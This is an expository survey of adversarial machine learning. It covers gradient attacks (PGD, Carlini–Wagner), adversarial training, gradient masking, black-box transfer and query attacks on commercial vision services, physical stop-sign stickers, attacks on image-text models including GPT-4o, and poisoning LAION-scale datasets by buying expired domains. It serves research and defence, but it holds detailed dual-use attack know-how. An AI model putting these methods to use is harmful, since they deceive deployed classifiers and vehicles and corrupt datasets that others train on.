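A gradient calculated at the original photograph is accurate only near it. After a large step, the loss may have curved away from the direction the gradient gave. Kurakin and colleagues therefore divided the fast gradient step into several smaller ones and recalculated the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied this method under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD:

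x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α × sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_k, y)))

Here k counts the steps and α is the step size. If a pixel has gone beyond the budget, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at brightness level 120, the budget is 8 levels and the step size is 2. After four upward steps the pixel is at 128. A fifth step takes it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. By then the other pixels have changed too, so the next gradient may point the other way and move the pixel down to 126. The fast gradient sign method would have moved it to 128 and left it there.

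The attacker can run the search several times, each from a different random point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of five images. The runs ended at many different altered images, often far apart, but their losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find changes that raise the loss much more than PGD's do. All the runs could still have missed a rare change that does.

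They also found successful changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image. Such a change would have lowered the loss in a linear model, so this finding is further evidence that the linear explanation is incomplete.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to Szegedy's problem of finding the smallest change, but with a better objective:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c × g(x + δ)

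g(x') = max( max over i ≠ t of Z_i(x') − Z_t(x'), −κ )

Z_i is the model's raw score for class i, called a logit, before the final step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities. The first part of g is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score. If the logits are 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "truck", and the target is "truck", then g is 9 − 1 = 8. When g reaches 0, "truck" is tied for the highest score. The number κ sets how far ahead the target has to be before the search stops increasing its lead, so a higher κ produces a more confident mistake. In this formula c multiplies g, so a higher c puts more weight on changing the answer.

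Each pixel must stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies within that range for any w, and searched over w without constraints instead of clipping out-of-range pixel values.

They chose g after testing seven objectives. The loss that Szegedy and colleagues had used did worst, requiring changes about three times as large as the best objective did. Near an ordinary image, the model's confidence in its answer is so high that the gradient of this loss is tiny, and c has to be very large for the search to move at all. Once the image has changed somewhat, the gradient grows enormously, and with such a large c, the size of the change has almost no influence on the search. The gap between logits has a steadier gradient, so one value of c can work throughout.

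With this attack, Carlini and Wagner found L2 changes between a half and a tenth the size of those earlier methods needed. The gain was smaller under L∞, for which they used a variant that penalises only pixels whose change exceeds a gradually falling threshold. The table gives their results for targeted attacks with randomly chosen targets. The percentages are success rates, and the brackets give the largest change to any pixel, averaged over successful attacks. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

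| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42% (0.26) | 51% (0.029) | 2% (0.064) |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100% (0.19) | 100% (0.014) | 99% (0.01) |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% (0.16) | 100% (0.013) | 100% (0.006) |

Most of the improvement over the fast gradient sign method comes from taking several steps. The better objective adds less here, although on ImageNet it made the changes so small that altering only the lowest bit of each pixel was enough to produce any chosen label. These improvements require more computation. To compare objectives, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per image and ran 10,000 gradient steps for each, or 200,000 in all. Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker who needs to alter only one.

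### Training on the attacks

Once attacks took little enough computation, developers could include them in training. Goodfellow and colleagues computed half of the loss from the original digits and half from fast-gradient versions of the same digits, which kept their correct labels. The error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on fast-gradient examples, and fell slightly on ordinary digits. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when large perturbations were allowed, networks trained this way had no resistance to PGD because they had adapted to the narrow range of images that a one-step attack produces.

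Mądry and colleagues stated the aim of adversarial training as a min–max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed changes, for instance changes of at most 8 brightness levels per pixel. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change to each picture that causes the most loss, and in the outer minimum, the developer looks for parameters that keep this loss low. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD to find damaging changes, computes the parameter gradient on the altered pictures and updates the parameters. It must run PGD again after each update because changes that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

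If the inner maximum were small for a picture, no attack could produce a high loss on it with a change in S. But PGD may not find the worst change, so the true maximum may be higher than the loss PGD reaches. A model's accuracy under any one attack is therefore an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack restricted to the same set of changes.

Adversarial training lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Against attacks with a budget of 8 levels, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty.

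The other main drawback of adversarial training is that it takes more computation. With seven steps of PGD, each parameter update takes eight gradient calculations, seven for the attack and one for the update itself, compared with one in normal training. The network must also be larger. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some of them gave the same answer for every image, though they could learn the task well with normal training.

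Researchers have looked for training methods that need less computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares a one-step method that adds random noise with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. At a budget of 8/255, the one-step method gave 22.68% accuracy under attack, close to the 23.78% for PGD. At 32/255, it gave 0%, against 4.13% for PGD. Developers also use fewer steps on ImageNet, which has larger pictures and many more of them. The four main models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with only three PGD steps.

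### Defences that hid the gradient

All these attacks need a useful gradient. A defence can make the gradient useless without increasing how much an image must change before the model misclassifies it. Researchers call this gradient masking. The attacks then fail, and the model looks robust until someone finds a useful gradient another way.

Defensive distillation was an early defense against adversarial images. The developer trains one network, uses its output probabilities as labels for a second network of the same size, and releases the second. During training, both networks divide their logits by a number T, called the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. After training, the developer sets T back to 1. In its designers' tests, defensive distillation reduced the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

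With T at 100, the second network learns logits about 100 times larger than usual to make up for the division. Suppose an ordinary network gives "cat" a logit of 5 and "dog" a logit of 2. The probability of "dog" is then about 5%. If both logits are 100 times larger, that probability falls to about 10^(−130), which a computer using 32-bit numbers rounds to zero. The gradient also becomes zero, so an attack based on the loss can't start. But the scaling doesn't change which pictures get a higher logit for "cat" than for "dog".

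In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the logits again before computing the gradient. With this and two other small modifications, an existing attack succeeded on 96.4% of images. Their own attack, which uses logits rather than probabilities, succeeded on 100%. It needed larger L2 changes than against an undefended network, averaging 0.60 instead of 0.33 on CIFAR-10.

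In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine papers on defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They found that seven of the defences relied on masked gradients, and they broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set for attackers.

An attacker can match the attack to the way a defence hides its gradient. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of 16 brightness levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero. Since the rounded picture closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the full defence to get the model's answer but leave out the rounding when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but accurate enough to follow over many steps. If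 a defence resizes or shifts the picture at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random versions. Other defences pass the picture through a long series of calculations, in which gradients shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker avoids that series by rewriting the problem in terms of other variables.

Under the new attacks, six of the seven defences kept between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh, on MNIST, kept 55%. Mądry's adversarial training, one of the two defences that didn't rely on masking, kept 47% on CIFAR-10, close to what its designers had reported. They had tested it with a strong attack and claimed less for it than the other designers had for theirs.

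Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack is failing because of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Attacks without access to the parameters do better than attacks with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

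Balli and colleagues report that adversarial training reduced the success rate of the Carlini–Wagner attack on their CT-scan model from nearly 50% to 7% without harming the model's performance. But the fast gradient sign method had succeeded 75% of the time against the undefended model, and the Carlini–Wagner attack should have come close to 100% because it has no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. The model outputs a single confidence number, which the researchers converted into four artificial logits, and this may have deprived the attack of useful gradients. The improvement may be real, but a better attack would probably succeed more than 7% of the time against the defended model.

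### Standard tests and current scores

A researcher who designs a defence has little incentive to find the attack that breaks it, and can choose weak attack settings without meaning to. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that use the same settings for every model. Two are automatic versions of PGD. One of these uses a loss based on the ratio of differences between logits, so the loss stays the same when every logit is multiplied by 100, as defensive distillation does in effect. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients.

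A model passes on an image only if all four attacks fail, because different attacks can succeed on different images. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40 of 100 images. Either one alone gives an accuracy of 60%, but if the two sets have no images in common, accuracy under both attacks is 20%.

Fixed settings make scores comparable, but they don't suit every defence. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a checklist that also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence, and a check that each attack has run long enough. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack. Its most popular test uses CIFAR-10 and limits perturbations to 8/255 under L∞.

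*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), published in July 2026, compares 186 models. The highest score it reports on that test is 75.28%, for a model that classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly. AutoAttack therefore finds a successful change for about one in five images the model normally gets right (18.3 of 93.6). The model dates from 2024, as do the newest entries in the comparison, so a later model may have done better.

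The top model uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a technique added to a network after adversarial training. It replaces values inside the network that are close to their usual average with the average itself, so small variations have no effect. This also makes the gradient zero over that range, which can hinder gradient attacks. Square Attack is a partial check, and an attack designed for this operation would be a stronger one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model with the same WideResNet-94-16 architecture first, perhaps because it uses an earlier copy of the leaderboard.

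Older scores have since been surpassed, but they show the rate of progress. Mądry's 45.8% in 2017 came from PGD alone, which is an easier test than AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, RobustBench lists 59.53% for a 2019 model, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% for a 2023 model. The gain from 2019 to 2024 is about 16 percentage points.

Accuracy on ordinary images has improved too, but Bunzel finds that robust models still trail normally trained ones. The leading robust model on CIFAR-10 is 5.9 points below the best normal model. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design, so Bunzel also compared robust models with normal models of the same or similar design. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, though about half of all matches were only approximate. On ImageNet, where every match was exact, the average gap was 8.5 points. The 30 robust ImageNet models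 averaged 73.1% on ordinary images and 46.7% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 budget.

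## Adversarial inputs to models the attacker cannot inspect

An attacker who doesn't have a model's parameters can't calculate its gradient. But he can often send it inputs and read the answers, and he may be able to train or download a similar model. Black-box attacks use one or both of these methods. In a transfer attack, he computes an adversarial example on a substitute model and tries it on the target. In a query attack, he sends the target many slightly different inputs and works out from its answers which changes bring it closer to a mistake.

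### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, attacked classifiers of handwritten digits using only the labels they returned. The attacker starts with about 100 digits and repeats four steps:

1. Send the pictures to the target and record its labels.
2. Train the substitute on the pictures and these labels.
3. Make a new picture from each existing one: x_new = x + λ × sign(∇ₓF_y(x)). Here F_y is the substitute's score for the recorded label and λ is the step size, 0.1 in most of the tests.
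4. Add the new pictures to the set.

Each round doubles the training set, so 100 digits become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. Each new picture is an existing one shifted in the direction that changes the substitute's answer fastest, and the target's labels for these pictures help locate the boundaries between its classes. Substitutes trained on pictures with random noise added instead failed to learn the task. Once the substitute is ready, the attacker runs the fast gradient sign method on it and submits the resulting pictures to the target.

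In one test, the researchers uploaded the MNIST training images to MetaMind, a company that trained a network on them automatically and kept its parameters hidden. Starting from 150 MNIST test digits and using a perturbation budget of 0.3, the attack caused the network to misclassify 84.24% of the altered digits. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%, although that substitute classified only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, so a substitute can be useful to an attacker even if it is a poor classifier.

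The substitute model doesn't have to be the same kind of model as the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the attack to pairs of quite different models, including decision trees, which have no gradient. The substitute's design still has some effect on how often the attack works. Against a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, the attack's success rate ranged from 43% to 76% across nine substitute designs, and the largest drop came from removing the layers specialised for images.

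Attackers can also use a substitute model to get around defences that hide the target's gradient. Defensive distillation stopped the fast gradient sign method when the researchers ran the attack directly on the defended model, but not when they ran it on a substitute, which had a normal gradient. Similarly, after adversarial training with a budget of 0.15, a direct attack with a budget of 0.3 succeeded on 10% of digits, while the transfer attack succeeded on 39%. Athalye and colleagues later listed a transfer attack outperforming a direct one as a sign of gradient masking. After adversarial training with a budget of 0.3, the transfer attack succeeded on only 1.3% of digits.

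### Estimating a direction from the answers

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, estimated the gradient from the target model's outputs. The obvious way to do this is to raise and lower one pixel value at a time and measure how the probabilities change. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so at two queries for each, a single gradient takes 536,406 queries.

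Their method changes all the pixels at once, in random patterns. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a cat classified as "truck". He adds a faint random pattern u₁ and the target gives "truck" a probability of 0.0103. When he subtracts the same pattern, the probability is 0.0098. The pattern helps, so he gives it a weight of +0.0005. For another pattern, u₂, the two probabilities are 0.0099 and 0.0101, and its weight is −0.0002. The weighted sum of the patterns is an estimate of the gradient:

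g = 1/(2nσ) × Σ [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ

P(t | x) is the probability the target gives class t for picture x, n is the number of patterns and σ is their strength. The attacker takes a projected gradient descent step using the sign of g, then estimates the gradient again. Ilyas's team used 50 altered copies per estimate, which is enough for only a rough estimate of the gradient's 268,203 values, but the errors are random and partly cancel over hundreds of steps.

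Many services don't return a full list of probabilities. If "truck" isn't among the labels returned for the cat photograph, the attacker can't measure how changes to the picture affect the probability of "truck". He therefore starts with a photograph of a truck and gradually blends in the cat, correcting the picture as he goes so that "truck" stays on the list. If the service returns labels without scores, he submits many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and counts how often the service still returns "truck". This count replaces the missing probability but requires far more queries.

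Later label-only attacks work at the decision boundary, where the target's answer changes. In the untargeted version of the attack that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, the attacker adds noise to the photograph until the target mislabels it. He then repeatedly halves the distance between the noisy picture and the original to find the boundary. There, a tiny random change can tip the answer either way. *QEBA* (2020), a related attack, gives the estimate as

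g = (1/B) × Σ φ(x + s × u_b) × u_b

where B is the number of random patterns, s is a small constant, and φ is +1 if the target gives the label the attacker wants and −1 if it doesn't. Far from the boundary, every φ would be the same and the sum would contain no information. The attacker moves along g, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original photograph, and repeats. According to *Back in Black* (2021), HopSkipJumpAttack did better than two earlier label-only attacks on MNIST defences when all three had the same number of queries.

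An attacker can also combine queries with substitute models. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) used 20 substitutes against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels photographs, and needed very few queries. The table compares the three approaches.

| Source | Target | What counts as success | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Digit classifier hosted by Amazon | Any wrong label | 96.19% | 800 in total |
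| Papernot and colleagues | Digit classifier hosted by Google | Any wrong label | 88.94% | 800 in total |
| Ilyas and colleagues, all probabilities | ImageNet classifier | A chosen label | 99.2% | 11,550 per image (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, top label and its probability | ImageNet classifier | A chosen label | 93.6% | 49,624 per image (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, top label only | ImageNet classifier | A chosen label | 90% | 2.7 million per image (median) |
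| *Surrogate Ensemble Search* | Google Cloud Vision | A different top label | 91% | 2.9 per image (mean) |

These rates aren't directly comparable. The digit attacks had a budget of 0.3, against about 0.05 for the others, and the researchers had supplied the training data for the Amazon and Google classifiers. The Cloud Vision test is lenient, because the service returns about ten labels per photograph and several may be correct. Changing the top label for a picture of skiers from "skiing" to "snow" counts as a success.

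It is much harder to make the target give a particular wrong label by transfer alone. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai, another commercial service, in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred. Their own method made Cloud Vision label a picture of skiers "dog", but this was a single image with a perturbation budget of 0.1. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that the attack took about 20,000 queries.

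Hiding the scores raises the attacker's costs. Clarifai charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so the median attack would cost about $22 if the service returned full probabilities and $6,500 if it returned only labels. The higher price protects a service against someone with many photographs to alter, but not against someone who needs to alter only one and can afford the queries.

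### Why examples transfer

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) has the best measurements of what makes transfer succeed. The researchers trained 60 models to recognise AI-generated or AI-altered pictures of faces, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet or on face recognition) and five sets of fake pictures. With a budget of 8/255, they then altered 2,000 fakes to fool each model in turn and tested the results on the other 59. To isolate the effect of one factor, they compared pairs of models that differed only in that factor.

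With AutoAttack, sharing a network design raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. With a Carlini–Wagner attack designed to survive small rotations, shifts and noise, the largest effects came from shared pretraining (21 points) and shared training data (19 points). The relative importance of the three factors therefore depends on the attack, and nobody has shown that the figures hold for models that do other tasks.

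On average, transfer was weak, with success rates of 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for the other attack. But if an attacker could pick the best of 60 to 80 versions of each picture, 64% of the fakes got through, even when no substitute had the target's design or its complete set of fakes. The attacker would need some way to find out which version worked. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites a finding by Katzir and Elovici that it is nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular example will transfer. The average is a fair estimate for someone with one attempt and a randomly chosen substitute, while someone who can keep uploading altered fakes until one is accepted may get closer to 64%. Even with the exclusions, a substitute could share the target's kind of pretraining and part of its data.

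These results do not explain why adversarial examples transfer. They transfer partly because the gradients of different models are related. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients of their substitutes correlated with those of the targets, so a change to an input that raised the loss of one tended to raise the loss of the other.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) offers a reason for such a correlation. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has separate directions to store them in, so the features overlap. Changing one feature also affects others, which an attacker can exploit. The researchers varied how strongly the training data pushed different models towards the same arrangement of features. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same, 33% when they were partly alike and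 5% when they were unrelated. These results come from a controlled setting, and it is still a conjecture that the same effect explains transfer between large commercial models.

Another conjecture is that models learn patterns that help predict the label but that people don't notice. Two networks trained on the same photographs would find many of the same patterns, and an attacker could change those patterns without changing what a person sees. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists this explanation and several others, such as overlapping regions of adversarial examples, and notes that results for some of them conflict.

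Adversarial training may give models a new shared weakness. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that ordinary projected gradient descent attacks transferred well between adversarially trained classifiers, even those with different designs, but poorly between other pairs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found strong transfer between adversarially trained models, and suggests that they all rely on the recognisable parts of an object. Unlike the first paper, it found that examples computed on these models also work against a wide range of other targets, including ordinary models. If all developers adopted the same defence, an attacker could prepare examples on any publicly available model that uses it.

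### Stickers on a stop sign

An attacker who alters a physical object can't control the pixels the camera records. The object's distance, angle and lighting vary, the printer changes the colours, and the camera may not pick up a faint pattern. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) therefore computed changes that work on average over many random transformations of the picture, a method called expectation over transformation. The resulting 3D-printed objects fooled classifiers from many viewpoints. The attacker can also print a conspicuous patch and place it beside any object. When such a patch from *Adversarial Patch* (2017) was placed on a table, a classifier labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

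Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, used stickers to make a classifier read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit. They searched for the sticker pattern δ with the lowest value of

λ × ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + average over photographs xᵢ of L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t)

The mask M confines the pattern to a few areas of the sign, which the researchers shaped to look like graffiti. NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The photographs xᵢ show stop signs from various distances and angles and in different light. The researchers also cropped some at random and changed their brightness. Tᵢ moves the pattern with the sign, so that it tilts or shrinks when the sign does. L is the loss for the target class t, "speed limit 45", and λ sets the penalty for a larger pattern. Because the search averages the loss over all the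 photographs, it favours a pattern that works fairly well in most conditions over one that works perfectly in a few.

In the stationary test, one set of black and white stickers succeeded at all 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet and up to 60 degrees, though sometimes narrowly. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, for example, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph with a phone camera, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

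The researchers had full access to their own classifier, which recognized only 17 types of sign. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand, which a car can't rely on. When they later cropped the images at random, the attack's success rate for "speed limit 45" averaged 70%.

A car needs a detector, which finds a sign somewhere in the scene before naming it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors on the original images and videos, and both recognised the altered signs about as well as real ones. They suggested that the attack failed because a detector's box around the sign is never exact, so the pattern keeps shifting inside it. But Eykholt and colleagues reported soon afterwards that an improved version of their attack had fooled one of the two detectors.

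The evidence from complete cars is mixed. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled the perception system of a commercial car. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested more broadly, on four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models. They recreated three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the detector, including the stop-sign method, and computed each on two substitute detectors. The cars differed in which signs they could read, so there were 30 combinations of attack, substitute, car and sign. Two worked in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer in the original papers. Both successes hid a stop sign from the same car, and one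 of them used the stop-sign method.

Wang's team found a possible reason. Three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they had passed it, even if it had been out of sight for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each, its chance of hiding the sign throughout is 0.9^20, or 12%. An attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to work only once, so even with a 10% chance at each of the 20 moments, it has an 88% chance of succeeding.

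But memory can't explain all the failed attacks. The one car without this kind of memory resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled twice did have it. Many of the other attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly to the cars' own detectors. The tests also covered only sunny afternoons, a speed of 5 mph and attacks that hide signs, which memory makes harder. They are good evidence that published success rates don't carry over to cars in general, but a particular car can still be vulnerable.

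### Language and image-text models

An attacker can't change a word slightly the way he can brighten a pixel. A language model processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary and converts each into a list of numbers. An attacker with the parameters can compute a gradient for those numbers, but moving them a small step almost never gives the numbers of another token, so he has to replace whole tokens and test the result. In a text of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace one token and 475 billion ways to replace two.

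There is also no agreed way to measure how small a change to a text is. The number of altered words is a poor guide, since adding "not" reverses a sentence, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and keep the meaning.

Errors are harder to define when a model generates text, because a good summary or translation can take many forms. Researchers have to score how far an output has moved from an acceptable one, or have people or another model judge it, so an attack's success rate depends partly on the scoring method. For models trained to refuse harmful requests, success usually means getting a harmful answer, and researchers have repeatedly found inputs that produce one.

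Image-text models describe pictures or answer questions about them in open-ended text, and an attacker can try to fool them by slightly altering the picture. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) attacked Florence-2, a publicly available model, and tried to make it mistake one object for another in four tasks: finding objects, locating a named object, writing a caption and naming what a region contains. Some attacks worked on all four tasks with a perturbation budget of 16/255, while others failed when the false object belonged to a different category from the real one. In what they call a preliminary test on a limited scale, the researchers also showed some of the altered pictures to GPT-4V, a commercial model from OpenAI, which mistook the cats in them for dogs.

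More recent attacks have worked against newer commercial models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) used several substitute models at once to compute altered images, and did better than earlier methods against GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that claims a success rate above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

Shared components are a plausible reason for this transfer. Many image-text models use a pretrained image encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the language model, and some widely used encoders are public. An attacker could compute changes to an image on a public encoder and hope that the target uses the same encoder or one trained on similar pictures. Shared pretraining measurably increased transfer in the deepfake experiments, which makes this explanation more plausible. But the companies don't publish the parameters of these commercial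 models, so outside researchers can't check whether a common encoder is the cause.

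## Public datasets altered through expired domains and timed edits

Hundreds of papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker can already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that would let an outsider do so. Both target web pages that a dataset is already known to use, so the attacker doesn't have to publish altered pictures and hope that a crawler collects them for the next dataset.

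Both attacks exploit the way curators publish large datasets. The five billion captioned images in the LAION-5B dataset would fill several hundred terabytes, and a curator who distributed copies would also run into copyright and privacy law. Many curators therefore publish a distributed dataset, a list of captions and web addresses from which each user downloads the images. In split-view poisoning, an attacker changes what those addresses return. Wikipedia instead publishes a snapshot dataset, a copy of its articles at a particular time. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker changes an article just before the snapshot is taken.

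Carlini and colleagues assumed an attacker with little money or skill and no inside help, who can only change what a few web pages contain. The attacker can't edit the captions or add addresses to the list, and the curator and the makers of the download software are honest.

### A picture's address changes hands

The holder of a domain name pays a recurring fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. Suppose a cat breeder has a photograph on her website, and a curator lists its address in a dataset with the caption "tabby cat on a sofa". A year later she lets the domain lapse, and an attacker registers it and puts a picture of a truck at the old address. The curator's list hasn't changed, and developers who already downloaded the dataset still have the cat photograph, but everyone who downloads it from then on gets a truck with a caption about a cat.

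The attacker doesn't need to know when anyone will download the dataset, because he controls the domain for as long as he pays the fee. He can also study the list before buying and pick the domains that host the most pictures per dollar or whose pictures have the captions he wants.

A hash of the list gives no protection against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces its images. LAION, the non-profit organisation that released LAION-5B, published hashes with the dataset, but computed them from the text of each address and caption, which stays the same when a domain is sold.

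Criminals were buying lapsed domains long before anyone connected them with training data. Carlini and colleagues cite purchases of defunct banks' domains and of domains from which other websites still loaded software. Compare the Cloud's *Expired Domains Have a Criminal Afterlife* (2026) reports an estimate by the security company Infoblox that buyers now re-register roughly 65,000 domains a day at the moment they expire. According to TechRadar's *Even dead websites aren't safe*, Infoblox found one group in control of more than 10,000 domains and estimated that it had spent over $7 million on expired names. Infoblox describes domains used for malware, scams and gambling sites, not for poisoning datasets, but these buyers already do every day everything that a dataset attacker would need to do.

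### What $60 and $1,000 buy

To measure the exposure, Carlini and colleagues used two data centres to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May 2022 and again in August. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups showed that it didn't exist, and as buyable only if a registrar also offered it for sale. They left out names held by squatters, who register lapsed domains to resell them, because buying from a squatter is often slow and expensive. Then they ranked the buyable domains by pictures per dollar and worked out how much of each dataset $1,000 would buy.

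The table gives their results for seven of the datasets. The shares in the fourth column are minimums, and the last column shows each share multiplied by the size of its dataset.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures on expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Pictures buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
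| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

A smaller budget is enough for many purposes. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures, for no more than $60 a year, roughly 0.15 cents per picture. With a budget of $1,000, the price would rise to about 0.5 cents per picture, because the attacker would buy the cheapest first. Earlier experiments had poisoned similar models by altering 0.01% of the data, though in those the attacker could also write the captions.

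Older datasets tend to have more images on expired domains, since the domain owners have had more time to stop paying. Age isn't the only factor, though, and in 2022 COYO-700M had a higher share of these images than a dataset four years older. The researchers checked COYO-700M on 30 August 2022, the day it was published, and found that an attacker could already have bought domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. The curators had taken nearly a year to collect the image addresses, and some of the domains had expired before the dataset was published.

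The face datasets have the highest percentages but few pictures, so $1,000 buys a thousand times as many pictures in LAION-400M as in PubFig. An attacker who needs a certain number of poisoned pictures rather than a certain share would choose the large, recent lists.

### Who was still downloading

Buying an expired domain only affects people who download the dataset afterwards, so a developer who reuses a colleague's copy from 2021 is unaffected. Carlini and colleagues therefore had to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets from the original addresses.

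The researchers bought six expired domains for each of the ten datasets: the three that hosted the most pictures and three chosen at random. For twelve months from August 2022, their server recorded every request to these domains. It answered each picture request with "not found", which makes download software skip the picture, so the study did not poison any data. The landing page explained the research and offered to return the domain to its former owner, but nobody asked for one back.

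The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers that weren't downloading the datasets. To separate these from real downloads, the researchers applied two rules to each IP address. An IP address counted as a download of a dataset only if, within some period, it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures that had been hosted on its six domains, including at least one from each domain. At least half of everything it requested from those domains also had to be pictures in the dataset. A search engine would normally fail one of these tests, because it requests other pages too or doesn't request most of the pictures.

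Each month, 2,401 IP addresses requested pictures from Conceptual Captions 3M, and 64 of them passed both tests. The paper's summary table has a lower figure for this dataset, at least 29 downloads a month. The minimum was 10 for LAION-400M and 2 or 3 for the least popular datasets. Over six months, the researchers counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

These were very likely real downloads, because most of the visitors requested the pictures in the same random order in which the dataset lists them, some over a few hours and others over several weeks. About 77% of the traffic also carried the signature of img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such lists.

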